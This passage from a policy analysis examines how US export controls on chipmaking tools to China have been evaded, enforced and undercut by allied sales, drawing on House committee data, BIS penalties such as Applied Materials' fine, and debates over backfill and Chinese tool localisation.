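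SMIC benefited from this gap soon after its listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* notes that Applied kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed. In November 2025 McGuire named new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that were still missing from the list. Their stated purpose is 28 nm production, but McGuire told Congress, without setting out the evidence, that they were working well below 28 nm.

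Huawei used the gap on a larger scale. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a network of fabs under Huawei's control would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, after buying almost nothing in 2022. That would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. One member, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a plant for gallium nitride chips across the street from PXW, an advanced logic fab that BIS had listed in December 2022. Pengjin wasn't on the list, so it could import nearly all the tools that PXW couldn't. Patel and colleagues think it absurd to expect such neighbours not to share. It is hard to disagree, though the location alone doesn't prove that they shared any tools.

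SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three more fabs with ties to Huawei, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. BIS listed them in December 2024, two months after the committee's leaders named them in a letter to the Commerce Department. The committee thinks Lam may have moved some of its sales from listed companies to substitutes like these.

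Lam's account partly fits this view. In 2024 its chief financial officer told investors that its large Chinese NAND customer, evidently YMTC, "went away in '23" because of the restrictions, and that its Chinese sales had recovered with "a different mix entirely". So the restrictions cut YMTC off from its most important etching supplier. But the remark doesn't show that Huawei's network replaced YMTC, because the new customers could have been ordinary fabs making older chips.

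The committee found that four of the five toolmakers together got 45% of their Chinese revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies that are now restricted. This figure doesn't measure evasion, because many of those companies were unrestricted when they bought the tools, and the committee also counts companies that appear only on military or investment lists, which don't require an export licence. The committee says it did not look for illegal sales and does not allege any.

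### The affiliates rule and its suspension

In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Kharon, a sanctions research firm, explains that the listed parties' stakes are added together. If one listed company owns 35% of a business and another owns 15%, the business is restricted. Any company that this business half-owns is restricted too, even though the listed companies together hold only 25% of it indirectly. A seller that knows a listed party has a stake but can't find out how large it is must get a licence.

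The rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parent or sister companies. The House committee traces SwaySure and PST to an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen, which also owns PXW. Even if BIS had had the affiliates rule in 2023, PXW's listing would not have covered SwaySure or PST unless BIS had also listed their common parent. But the rule would cover any new SMIC fab in which SMIC holds at least half the shares.

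The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks. The law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and China agreed to suspend its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had also given 16 American organisations two more months' relief from its own export controls. The gap for subsidiaries is therefore still open in early December 2026, and whether it closes in January probably depends on trade talks.

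BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save companies about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters. That is a small number for a rule that covers every industry, perhaps because few exporters sell to such subsidiaries or because most would drop the customer rather than apply. A single application can also cover many expensive tools, so the number is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

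Even with the rule suspended, a seller probably still breaks the law if the subsidiary is acting as a front for its listed parent, and BIS expects exporters to check where the goods will end up. But to prove a violation, BIS has to show more than that the parent owns the subsidiary.

### Factories outside the United States

Until December 2024, an American toolmaker could also supply some listed fabs directly if it made the machine abroad. Patel and colleagues describe an etching chamber that Lam could not export from its American factories to an advanced Chinese fab. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia, as long as no US persons helped make, sell, install or service it and controlled American parts stayed within the 25% limit. Applied Materials and KLA could do the same from Singapore.

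The December 2024 rules largely closed this route for fabs with the Footnote 5 label. McGuire told Congress that American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed over the next three months, and took this as a sign that the measure had worked. It probably contributed, but McGuire did not say how far sales fell. BIS also listed SwaySure, PST and SiEn in December, so they lost their easy access to tools from American factories as well as foreign ones. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted companies also dipped slightly in early 2025, although the new rules exempted tools shipped from their home countries. Some Chinese fabs may have been ordering less because they had already stocked up.

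### Applied Materials' shipments through South Korea

The best-documented illegal sales to SMIC involved ion implanters, machines that fire ions into silicon. Applied made the main parts in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China until September 2020. On 25 September, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to send SMIC many kinds of tool. Applied requested licences, but it also sped up a plan, discussed since the spring, to finish the machines in South Korea. One manager told staff to go "into hyper drive" on Korea. Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine to fill a SMIC order, then sent it with the remaining parts to South Korea, where an Applied subsidiary finished it, tested it and shipped it to SMIC.

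Applied's trade specialists thought that enough work in South Korea would turn an American machine into a foreign one. They borrowed the idea of "substantial transformation" from customs law and emphasised the hours of labour. Export law has no such test. BIS ruled that the machines were still American because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts came from Gloucester. Lam's sales from Malaysia were legal and Applied's from South Korea were not, although both companies supplied restricted Chinese fabs from factories in Asia.

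Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied shipped equipment for 54 implanters, worth $118 million, to SMIC and its listed subsidiaries. It also tried to ship equipment for two more. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, which is twice the value of all 56 and the most the law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), published on 11 February, calls this the second-highest penalty in the agency's history and says the employees responsible have left. Freifeld and Ward note that Reuters had reported a criminal investigation in 2023. More than three years passed between the last attempted shipment and the penalty.

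These machines may have helped SMIC make 7 nm chips. SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South, was one of six listed subsidiaries that received Applied implanters after the listing, early enough that the machines could have been used to make the chip in Huawei's Mate 60. SMIC also told Applied that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing fabs. But SMIC had bought 180 tools from Applied for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Most of them didn't need a licence, and many still run today.

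BIS might also have approved the implanters if Applied had waited, since they were ordinary tools under the lenient policy of the time. Applied's managers worried about delay as well as refusal, because competitors were telling SMIC that they could deliver immediately. If BIS would have granted the licences, the illegal shipments only got SMIC the machines some months sooner.

A fine of twice the sale price deters companies only if they expect BIS to catch them. For example, a toolmaker that made 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales would gain on average from selling illegally if the chance of a fine were below one in four. Losing the right to export would hurt Applied far more than a fine, since about 90% of its revenue came from abroad. BIS suspended that punishment for three years, on condition that Applied pays the fine and audits its exports.

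In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony as head of BIS, Kessler describes two other settlements from the year to July 2026. Cadence Design Systems received a $95 million penalty for illegally exporting chip-design software, and Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over electronics and car software that reached a listed company. Neither case involved fab tools. Kessler cites a rise in BIS's total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as proof of tougher enforcement. But one large settlement can change a year's total, and cases take years to finish, so the increase doesn't show whether BIS is now catching a larger share of illegal sales.

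### TSMC's chips for Huawei

Another enforcement failure involved chips and made Chinese fabs look better than they were. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got around the ban on using TSMC by obtaining wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, and through other design firms. They blame TSMC for weak checks on who the final customer was.

In October 2024 they put the quantity at thousands of wafers, which they considered small compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for Huawei's AI chip. The later estimate of roughly $500 million in purchases suggests a larger quantity. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, Huawei would have received 50,000 wafers. Each has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size used in Huawei's 2025 AI chip. If 60% of the dies worked, Huawei would have had 2.4 million, enough for 1.2 million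 processors with two dies each.

Analysts who assumed that SMIC had made all those dies would have greatly overestimated its output. The House committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 using only Chinese production. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 800,000, and stockpiled TSMC dies could explain much of the difference. Official pessimism about Chinese yields may also explain some of it.

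BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approval. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It left fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, several Chinese AI chip companies were still using the supply chains of Samsung and TSMC, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). Counting Chinese-branded AI chips can therefore still overstate Chinese fabs' output, even when the foreign production is legal.

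### Known violations beside lawful sales

The sums below measure different things over different periods, and the first includes part of the second, but the differences in scale are clear.

| Purchases | Approximate value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers, 2024 | $38 billion | No illegality alleged by the House committee |
| Foreign tools for Huawei's fab network, 2024 (estimate) | $7.3 billion | Mostly legal while the fabs were unlisted |
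| SMIC's purchases from Applied, 2016 to 2020 | $1.4 billion | Legal, mostly without a licence |
| Huawei's TSMC wafers (estimate) | $500 million | Bought through other companies to avoid the ban |
| Applied's implanters for SMIC, 2021 to 2022 | $118 million | Illegal |

Smuggling on the known scale could not have equipped China's leading fabs. Chinese customers spent about $23 billion with the five toolmakers in 2022, and Applied's illegal shipments equal about 0.5 percent of that. Investigators surely miss some violations, but illegal sales would have to be nearly 20 times as large as Applied's to reach even a tenth of that spending. A few illegal machines can still matter a great deal if a fab has no substitute, as SMIC's complaint about the Beijing bottleneck suggests.

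Critics are therefore mostly blaming enforcement for weak rules. Patel and colleagues describe egregious "sanctions violations", but their main examples, sales to an unlisted fab next to a listed one and the shipment of a machine from Malaysia, were legal at the time unless the seller knew about a forbidden use. Even a perfectly staffed BIS would have had to allow many of these sales.

### How much BIS can check

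BIS has few people for the work it is supposed to do. In July 2026 its enforcement unit had a budget of $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials overseas, according to Kessler. The unit covers American exports of all kinds, not only chipmaking tools, and its annual budget is less than half of Applied's fine. Kessler said its staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and the number of officials overseas has since grown. The administration wants 65 in the 2027 budget year, along with 669 enforcement positions and $301 million for the enforcement unit. It may not get them, because it requested $303 million for the whole agency for 2026 and $235 million was approved, according to Torres Trade Law.

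GAO found that funding for BIS roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose only from 403 to 585. It also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. More officers abroad could check whether tools stay in the fabs that ordered them, and more analysts could trace who owns a new buyer. The added staff would help most if the rules made more of these sales illegal.

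### The letters about Hua Hong

In April 2026 the Commerce Department acted against fabs that were not on the Entity List. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 28 April that the department had sent letters ordering several toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants where American officials suspected advanced production. Lam, Applied and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. Their shares fell by 3.1%, 5.8% and 4.7% that day, so investors evidently expected them to lose sales.

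The plants show how hard it is for a seller to identify an advanced fab. The website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, describes Fab 6 in Shanghai as a 28/22 nm plant. Reuters' sources said Huali had been developing a 7 nm process there since 2025 and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other plant, Fab 8a, does not appear on the website, and sources believed it was still under construction.

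BIS can send such letters quickly, without writing a regulation, but they bind only the companies that receive them. Letters to Lam, Applied and KLA in 2022 later became general rules, but under the second Trump administration BIS has not always turned its letters into rules. McGuire called the Hua Hong letters overdue and said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The December 2024 rule would not necessarily stop those shipments, because its broad controls cover only fabs with the Footnote 5 label.

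McGuire had warned Congress five months earlier that Huali was developing a 7 nm process and wasn't on the Entity List, so BIS was slow to act even on public information. The delay may have mattered more at the new fab than at Fab 6. Fab 6 already had equipment, while a new fab has to buy nearly everything and is much easier to stop. Even so, Hua Hong may be able to equip the new fab with foreign or Chinese tools instead.

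### Whether a list can keep up

SemiAnalysis and McGuire agree more than the labels "tighter enforcement" and "country-wide controls" suggest. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese companies can set up new fabs faster than BIS can list them. They would treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in China. They still think the system can be repaired, and their proposals include requiring a licence for any tool with American content that goes to a restricted fab. That would stop sales to those fabs from foreign factories, but BIS would still need to know which fabs to restrict.

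McGuire wants to add more companies to the list but thinks a list can't be enough, and would also control sales to the whole of China of all tools capable of making advanced chips. This is more practical because a seller can tell whether a machine is going to China much more easily than whether a Shenzhen start-up will share it with its neighbour. The country-wide refusal of EUV is a good precedent, since no Chinese chipmaker is known to have bought an EUV machine.

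The US restriction on advanced AI chips, which covers all of China, is a less encouraging example. Patel and colleagues found Nvidia's H100s for sale there in 2024, and Kessler describes an indictment over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Chipmaking tools are harder to smuggle because they are large and need expert installation, so fewer should get through a country-wide control. Enforcing it would still require investigators, because a country-wide rule would not have made it easier to spot shipments like Applied's implanters, which went through South Korea in several boxes.

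A broad control would also stop sales to fabs that make only older chips. Patel and colleagues say toolmakers exaggerate the cost of restrictions, and show that the American ones did very well in the two years after October 2022, but they say this was mainly because of China. In 2024 China supplied 36% to 44% of each of the five toolmakers' revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). Two years of growing sales to China are poor evidence that the companies could easily do without most of those sales. A better argument for that conclusion comes from the toolmakers' executives, who say that if fabs don't get built in China, chipmakers will build them elsewhere and still need the machines.

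## The view that US controls fail when allies keep selling

Some critics think US controls are bound to fail as long as allied companies can keep selling to China. The controls can keep a machine out of a Chinese fab only if the machine falls under US jurisdiction, however well the United States enforces them. Most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron ship from their home countries falls outside that jurisdiction because BIS exempts 33 countries.

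In this view, US controls fail strategically because a Chinese fab that loses an American supplier buys a similar machine from a supplier in an allied country and keeps making advanced chips. Such replacement sales are known as backfill. The controls also do commercial harm, because the American company loses the revenue, spends less on research and falls behind the rival that took its customer.

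People who want opposite policies make this argument. According to Patel and colleagues, American toolmakers use it to lobby for looser controls. McGuire uses it to argue that allied companies should face the American rules too. Proving that allied sales replace American ones would therefore not settle whether to loosen the American rules or extend them to allied companies.

### A fab that needs ten kinds of tool

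Suppose every new production line needs ten different machines that cost $10 million each. Only a Dutch company makes the scanner, and only a Japanese company makes the track. American and Japanese companies both make the other eight, and the fab prefers the American versions. Each line therefore earns American companies $80 million, the Dutch company $10 million and the Japanese track maker $10 million.

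The United States then bans its companies from selling to the fab. The fab buys all eight machines from Japan and builds as many lines as before. American revenue falls to zero, and Japanese revenue rises from $10 million to $90 million a line. If the Japanese machines are slightly worse and each of the eight ruins 1% of the chips, the fab gets about 92% as many working chips (0.99^8), which is a nuisance but doesn't stop production.

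If instead one of the eight, an inspection machine, comes only from the United States, the fab can't complete another line after the ban and has no reason to buy the other nine machines. The Dutch and Japanese companies lose their sales as well. If the fab has three inspection machines in storage, it can build three more lines first, and Japanese companies will do very well in the meantime. The lines it already has keep running until their own inspection machines fail.

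A ban therefore stops a fab from expanding if, for at least one kind of tool, every country that makes a usable version joins the ban and the fab runs out of machines it has stored or can borrow from a neighbour. Otherwise, the ban moves sales from one country to another and perhaps raises the fab's costs.

The example also suggests that if an American ban is stopping a fab from expanding, allied sales of new machines to that fab should eventually fall too. If those sales keep rising, the fab is evidently still getting every kind of tool it needs from somewhere.

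### Which tools the United States can withhold alone

The table sorts some important tools by whether Washington could cut them off by controlling only what American companies sell.

| Kind of tool | Main makers outside China | Is an American ban enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | No, it needs the Netherlands |
| DUV immersion scanners | ASML, Nikon | No, it needs the Netherlands and Japan |
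| Tracks | Tokyo Electron | No, it needs Japan |
| Very cold ("cryogenic") etchers for the newest NAND | Lam, Tokyo Electron | No, it needs Japan |
| Etchers for insulating films and copper | Lam, Applied, Tokyo Electron | No, and China's AMEC is a rival too |
| Machines for the hardest inspection jobs | Mainly KLA and Applied | Probably, for some types |
| Certain specialised etching and deposition tools | Lam or Applied | Yes, if no foreign version will do |

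Cryogenic etchers are the clearest case of a tool that the US and its allies need to control together. Patel and colleagues say that only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make them, so a ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market. They call this a "lose-lose" outcome, though they add that Tokyo Electron might have won those customers anyway with a better machine. For more ordinary etchers, they expect AMEC to take the business whatever Washington does.

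The last two rows support the view that the United States can act alone. By the logic of the ten-tool fab, one essential tool that only American firms make would be enough, so the eleven that the Commerce Department counted, according to Fuller, would be far more than Washington needs.

That is hard to reconcile with what happened at SMIC South, the fab that houses China's largest 7 nm line. McGuire told Congress that the fab was "completely cut off from all U.S. technology" but that allied machines and maintenance had helped it expand and improve its yields. A fab without eleven essential tools could not have expanded for long. SMIC South may have had enough American machines in stock, or been able to use those in the connected SMIC building next door. It may also have used foreign or Chinese machines that were worse than the American ones but good enough.

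This last possibility is a reason to be careful with the number eleven. Even if only an American company makes the best machine for a job, other companies may make machines that can do it. SMIC South already accepts slow, expensive processes that no fab with a free choice would use, so a monopoly that would worry TSMC might matter less to SMIC.

US companies can also specialise in a tool without being its only suppliers. Applied's managers feared in 2020 that competitors could deliver ion implanters to SMIC immediately. If they were right, refusing Applied a licence would have changed little except which company supplied the machines.

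### What the House investigation found

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, provides the best evidence on who sells to China's restricted chipmakers. The committee spent eleven months on it and obtained sales data from all five big toolmakers. The data cover financial years 2022 to 2024, which end in different months for different companies, and the first months of 2025. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so currency swings don't affect the trends. It assumed the companies' figures were accurate and hasn't published the underlying documents.

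Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion for machines and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. Eight companies were among every toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers over the three years. Five of them are now under US restrictions: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn.

The increase was especially large in lithography. China bought 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of ASML's older, dry machines rose from 36% to 64%. When the Dutch government stopped sales of the newer immersion models, Chinese orders for them fell to zero, but orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

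The important comparison for backfill is of sales to companies already on a US restricted list when they bought the machines. The 2022 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes the committee gives.

| Sales to companies restricted at the time | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, Lam and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

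American companies made more than half of these sales in 2022 and only 16% in 2024. The committee concluded that US controls had put American toolmakers at a disadvantage, because foreign toolmakers could sell billions of dollars of equipment a year to companies that American ones had to avoid.

A note in the same document contradicts the American figures, giving 16% growth where the main text gives a 56% fall. The note is probably wrong, because the dollar amount and the shares of revenue agree with the 56% fall. Some of Applied's data also don't separate sales before a customer's listing from sales after it, so the American total is less exact than it looks.

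### Whether allied companies took over American sales

The table shows less replacement of American companies by allied ones than it first appears to. ASML made $2.98 billion of the $4.21 billion, or 71%, and most of its sales can't have replaced American ones because American companies don't sell production scanners. ASML does compete with them in some smaller product lines, as the House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges.

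ASML's sales still support the strategic half of the argument, since a fab needs scanners as much as etchers, but they do little to support the commercial half, because no American company lost those sales. Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with Lam and Applied, sold $1.23 billion to restricted companies. Even if all of those sales had replaced American ones, they would amount to about 3% of what China paid the five toolmakers in 2024. Smaller Japanese and European toolmakers, which the committee did not examine, may also have taken some sales from American companies.

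The tripling is also partly due to a longer list of restricted companies, because BIS added YMTC in December 2022. If a Japanese company sold $500 million of equipment to SMIC and $500 million to YMTC in both 2022 and 2024, its measured sales to restricted companies would double, from $500 million to $1 billion, even though neither customer bought more. The committee doesn't publish sales by customer, so outsiders can't correct for this effect.

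General growth in the toolmakers' Chinese sales explains much of the rest. According to the committee, restricted companies' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue rose by 50%. If sales to these companies more than tripled over the same period, the two toolmakers' total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled. McGuire misreported this in testimony to Congress, saying that their Chinese revenue had grown by only 50%, which makes the shift towards restricted customers look considerably larger than it was.

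American companies also kept selling to similar customers. In 2024 two of the three American toolmakers together got 20% of their worldwide revenue from Chinese companies that were under restrictions by February 2025, compared with 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. But most of the American sales went to companies that the US government had not yet restricted at the time, while nearly half of the allied sales went to companies it had already restricted. Patel and colleagues thought that American companies were supplying more than half of the equipment going to Huawei's fab network in 2024, so allied companies had hardly displaced them there.

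Listing a company also did not always keep American machines out. The committee obtained two toolmakers' licence records, mostly from 2021 to 2024, for sales to SMIC and its affiliates. The table shows SMIC as restricted, but BIS had approved 149 of the toolmakers' 262 applications and denied 27, with the rest pending or returned. The committee thinks the approvals were very likely for less advanced equipment.

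Stockpiling explains the overall surge better than backfill does. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024) found that American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' sales were all growing faster in China than elsewhere. If allied companies had mainly been taking American business, American sales in China should have suffered. CSIS thinks Chinese chipmakers were buying early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, both said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many of the machines were therefore probably waiting to be installed.

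Another reason, toolmakers told the House committee, was that customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, which freed capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. China was also building many fabs for older chips. McGuire says that almost 60% of the fabs for chips at 28 nm and above that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that state-owned companies' share of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue rose from 42% in 2022 to 69% in 2024, which is consistent with a government-funded building programme.

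Stockpiling and mature-chip expansion can't explain everything, though. PXW, the listed logic fab in Huawei's network, was a top-30 Chinese customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron but of none of the American companies. This is the closest to a clear case of backfill in the committee's findings. But a fab also needs tools that those two companies don't make, such as inspection machines. PXW must have got these elsewhere, perhaps from smaller suppliers or from the unlisted fab across the street.

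YMTC is another likely case. It kept advancing after Lam lost it as a customer, and its stocks of American machines, its Japanese suppliers and its Chinese suppliers could all have contributed.

So the investigation gives good evidence that American restrictions did not deprive listed fabs of new equipment, but much weaker evidence that Tokyo Electron or anyone else profited at the expense of American companies. The two claims would also call for different remedies. If the main problem is ASML's scanners, Dutch controls on that one product line would solve most of it, and Japan would have less need to copy every American rule on etching and deposition.

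### Chinese sales since 2024

The surge has since eased. China's share of Applied's revenue peaked at 45% in the first quarter of the company's 2024 financial year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*. It was 36% for that whole year, or roughly $9.8 billion. In the year to October 2025, China accounted for 28% of revenue from machines and service, or less than $8 billion. Gary Dickerson, Applied's chief executive, blamed several changes in trade rules for shrinking the part of the Chinese market that the company could reach, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025).

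ASML's sales to China have also fallen, but less sharply than China's share of its revenue. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026 (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026) and forecasts total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion (金融界, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*, 2026). That implies Chinese sales of about €9 billion, compared with about €10 billion in 2024, when China's share was 36%. The share has nearly halved mainly because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown so fast.

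In December 2024, BIS tightened its rules but exempted allied companies. If those companies were steadily taking over the sales that American companies lost, their Chinese revenue should have held up better afterward, but ASML's has not grown. This is a weak test, because ASML and Applied mostly sell different machines and many Chinese fabs already had more equipment than they could install. Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted fabs would be a better test, but the House data end in spring 2025.

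Rivals can also backfill only if they have machines to spare. In 2023 toolmakers did, because other customers were buying less. By October 2026 ASML was warning that it could not keep up with demand for AI chips, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). It had planned to raise its capacity for standard EUV and immersion machines by about 30% each in 2027, but already considered that too little. When supply is this tight, a Chinese fab seeking another supplier may have to wait or pay more, even where the law allows the sale.

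### Lost sales and research budgets

The commercial half of the argument begins with the sales that the three American companies have lost. Their sales to customers already on a restricted list fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024, or 2% of their combined revenue. They also lost sales they would have made if Chinese demand had grown without controls. Patel and colleagues quote a broader estimate from Dickerson, who told investors in 2024 that trade rules had shut Applied out of more than 10% of the Chinese market.

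Applied sold about $9.8 billion of equipment and services to China in its 2024 financial year. If those sales came from 90% of the market, and Applied would have done equally well in the 10% that the controls closed to it, that 10% would have brought in roughly $1.1 billion, or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The true figure could be higher, because the fabs that Applied couldn't supply buy more advanced machines. If research spending moves in line with revenue, it would be about 4% lower than without the controls.

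A loss of 4% matters, but it is far from a "death spiral." Representative Lofgren and Senator Padilla, both of California, said in 2024 that some companies risked one. Patel and colleagues call that claim absurd. They show that American toolmakers' gross margins and research spending both rose in the two years after October 2022, while their revenue stayed close to record levels through a chip industry downturn.

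Those gains depended on Chinese sales, so later years are a better test. Applied's Chinese revenue fell by around a fifth in the 2025 financial year, yet Applied Materials (2025) reported record total revenue of $28.37 billion, up 4%. Revenue rose another 21% the next year, to $34.45 billion (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). Quarterly revenue rose from $6.80 billion in late 2025 to $9.12 billion in the quarter that Applied Materials reported in August 2026, and then to $10.41 billion in the following quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations*).

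These results fit what toolmakers' executives have told investors for years. In July 2024 Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said the company's long-term sales model had no specific China element because it starts from global demand for wafers, regardless of where they are made. CSIS similarly concludes that the controls changed which tools China bought and where advanced fabs were built, but probably not how much equipment the world needed.

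Applied might have earned even more with free access to China, so its record revenue doesn't prove that the controls cost it nothing. The AI boom has also made 2026 an unusually easy year to lose a customer. Suddenly losing the whole Chinese market would have hurt toolmakers badly in 2023, when Chinese orders were filling the gap left by other customers. The industry is now short of machines, and ASML's customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, so ASML will probably find another buyer for any immersion scanner it can't sell to China. A broad ban would therefore cost toolmakers much less in 2027 than it would have in 2023.

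CSIS gives a different reply to the argument about research money, using the example of the United States selling nuclear submarines to China. The sales would earn American shipyards money, but China would copy the submarines and keep funding its own, so nobody thinks the money would leave America further ahead. This is a persuasive argument against selling China a machine it can't get elsewhere. It is less persuasive for a tool that Tokyo Electron also makes, because China can buy and study the Japanese version, and the American company loses the sale for little benefit. Patel and colleagues would therefore avoid American-only bans on the harder tools wherever a capable foreign competitor exists.

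### Designing out American parts

Toolmakers can also respond to controls by reducing the American content of their products. This can be quite easy for equipment that falls under US rules only because of its American parts. If a foreign company's $10 million machine contains $3 million of controlled American parts, it is over the usual 25% threshold, but the company can bring it down to the threshold by replacing $500,000 of those parts with Japanese ones. The American parts maker then loses sales on every machine the company builds this way, including those sold outside China.

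American toolmakers have themselves moved much of their production abroad. CSIS compared the three companies' equipment sales to China with US customs figures for chipmaking tools exported there. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024, so the share shipped from the United States fell from nearly all to about a third. People in the industry told CSIS that companies made much of the early shift to legally avoid controls that applied only to shipments from the United States.

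The ratio rose fastest as the rules tightened, although companies have other reasons to build in Singapore or Malaysia and the move began before the broad controls of 2022. The December 2024 rules came too late to bring those factories back. This is probably the best-documented commercial harm from the controls, and it hurt American workers more than the companies, which kept the sales.

Industry sources told CSIS that some Chinese buyers now require both foreign and American suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the work. One Japanese executive planned to run duplicate supply chains, one for each bloc.

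McGuire thinks foreign toolmakers can't remove enough American technology from their products to escape a determined US government. A Japanese company can replace an American pump or power supply, but a single chip made with American technology can trigger the December 2024 rules. To escape them, the company would need chips from a fab with no American tools. According to McGuire, China is the only country trying to build such a fab.

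## The view that the controls speed up China's own toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers used to struggle to find customers in China. A fab that saves a million dollars on an unproven etching machine can lose far more in ruined wafers, so Chinese chipmakers that could buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron usually did. In 2018 a state newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import. *Summary of Chokepoints*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the articles partly blamed Chinese companies for preferring trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones.

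Some critics think the American controls help Beijing by pushing Chinese fabs toward domestic toolmakers. A fab that can no longer buy from Lam has to try AMEC or Naura, and a fab that still can has good reason to prepare for losing access. On this view, the controls leave China with fewer chips now but help it build a tool industry that will make later controls useless. This is a harder problem for Washington than backfill, which it can at least ask Japan and the Netherlands to stop.

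### What toolmakers gain when customers lose their choice

Toolmakers learn a great deal from machines that run day and night in a working fab. As an invented example, suppose a fab needs 100 new etchers a year and, given the choice, buys ten of them from a Chinese company. Suppose also that the machines' fault rate falls by 20% each time the number in use doubles. Going from ten machines to 100 then cuts the fault rate roughly in half (0.8^3.3 = 0.48). At ten machines a year, the company needs a decade to reach 100. If a ban makes the fab buy all 100 from the Chinese company, the company gets there in a year, but the fab has to put up with 90 more of the early, unreliable machines.

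*Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in the US policy journal American Affairs, makes the fullest case that the controls have sped up China's own toolmakers. It describes AMEC and Naura replacing American suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, and gaining experience there that they would otherwise have built up much more slowly. It predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab could probably run with half its tools made in China, even without government support. According to the essay, Chinese engineers and company officials would have considered this undesirable and impractical before October 2022.

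CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, written in early 2026, puts more weight on the government. Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese for decades, with disappointing results. The controls gave those companies their own reason to, so customers, toolmakers and officials began to want the same thing. In September 2026, Hale's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reported on another study that reached a similar conclusion.

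The Chinese state also pays for much of this. The CSIS localisation study cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the chip industry since 2014, nearly three times the $52.7 billion in the American CHIPS Act. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main chip investment fund, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A newer venture fund may raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other technologies.

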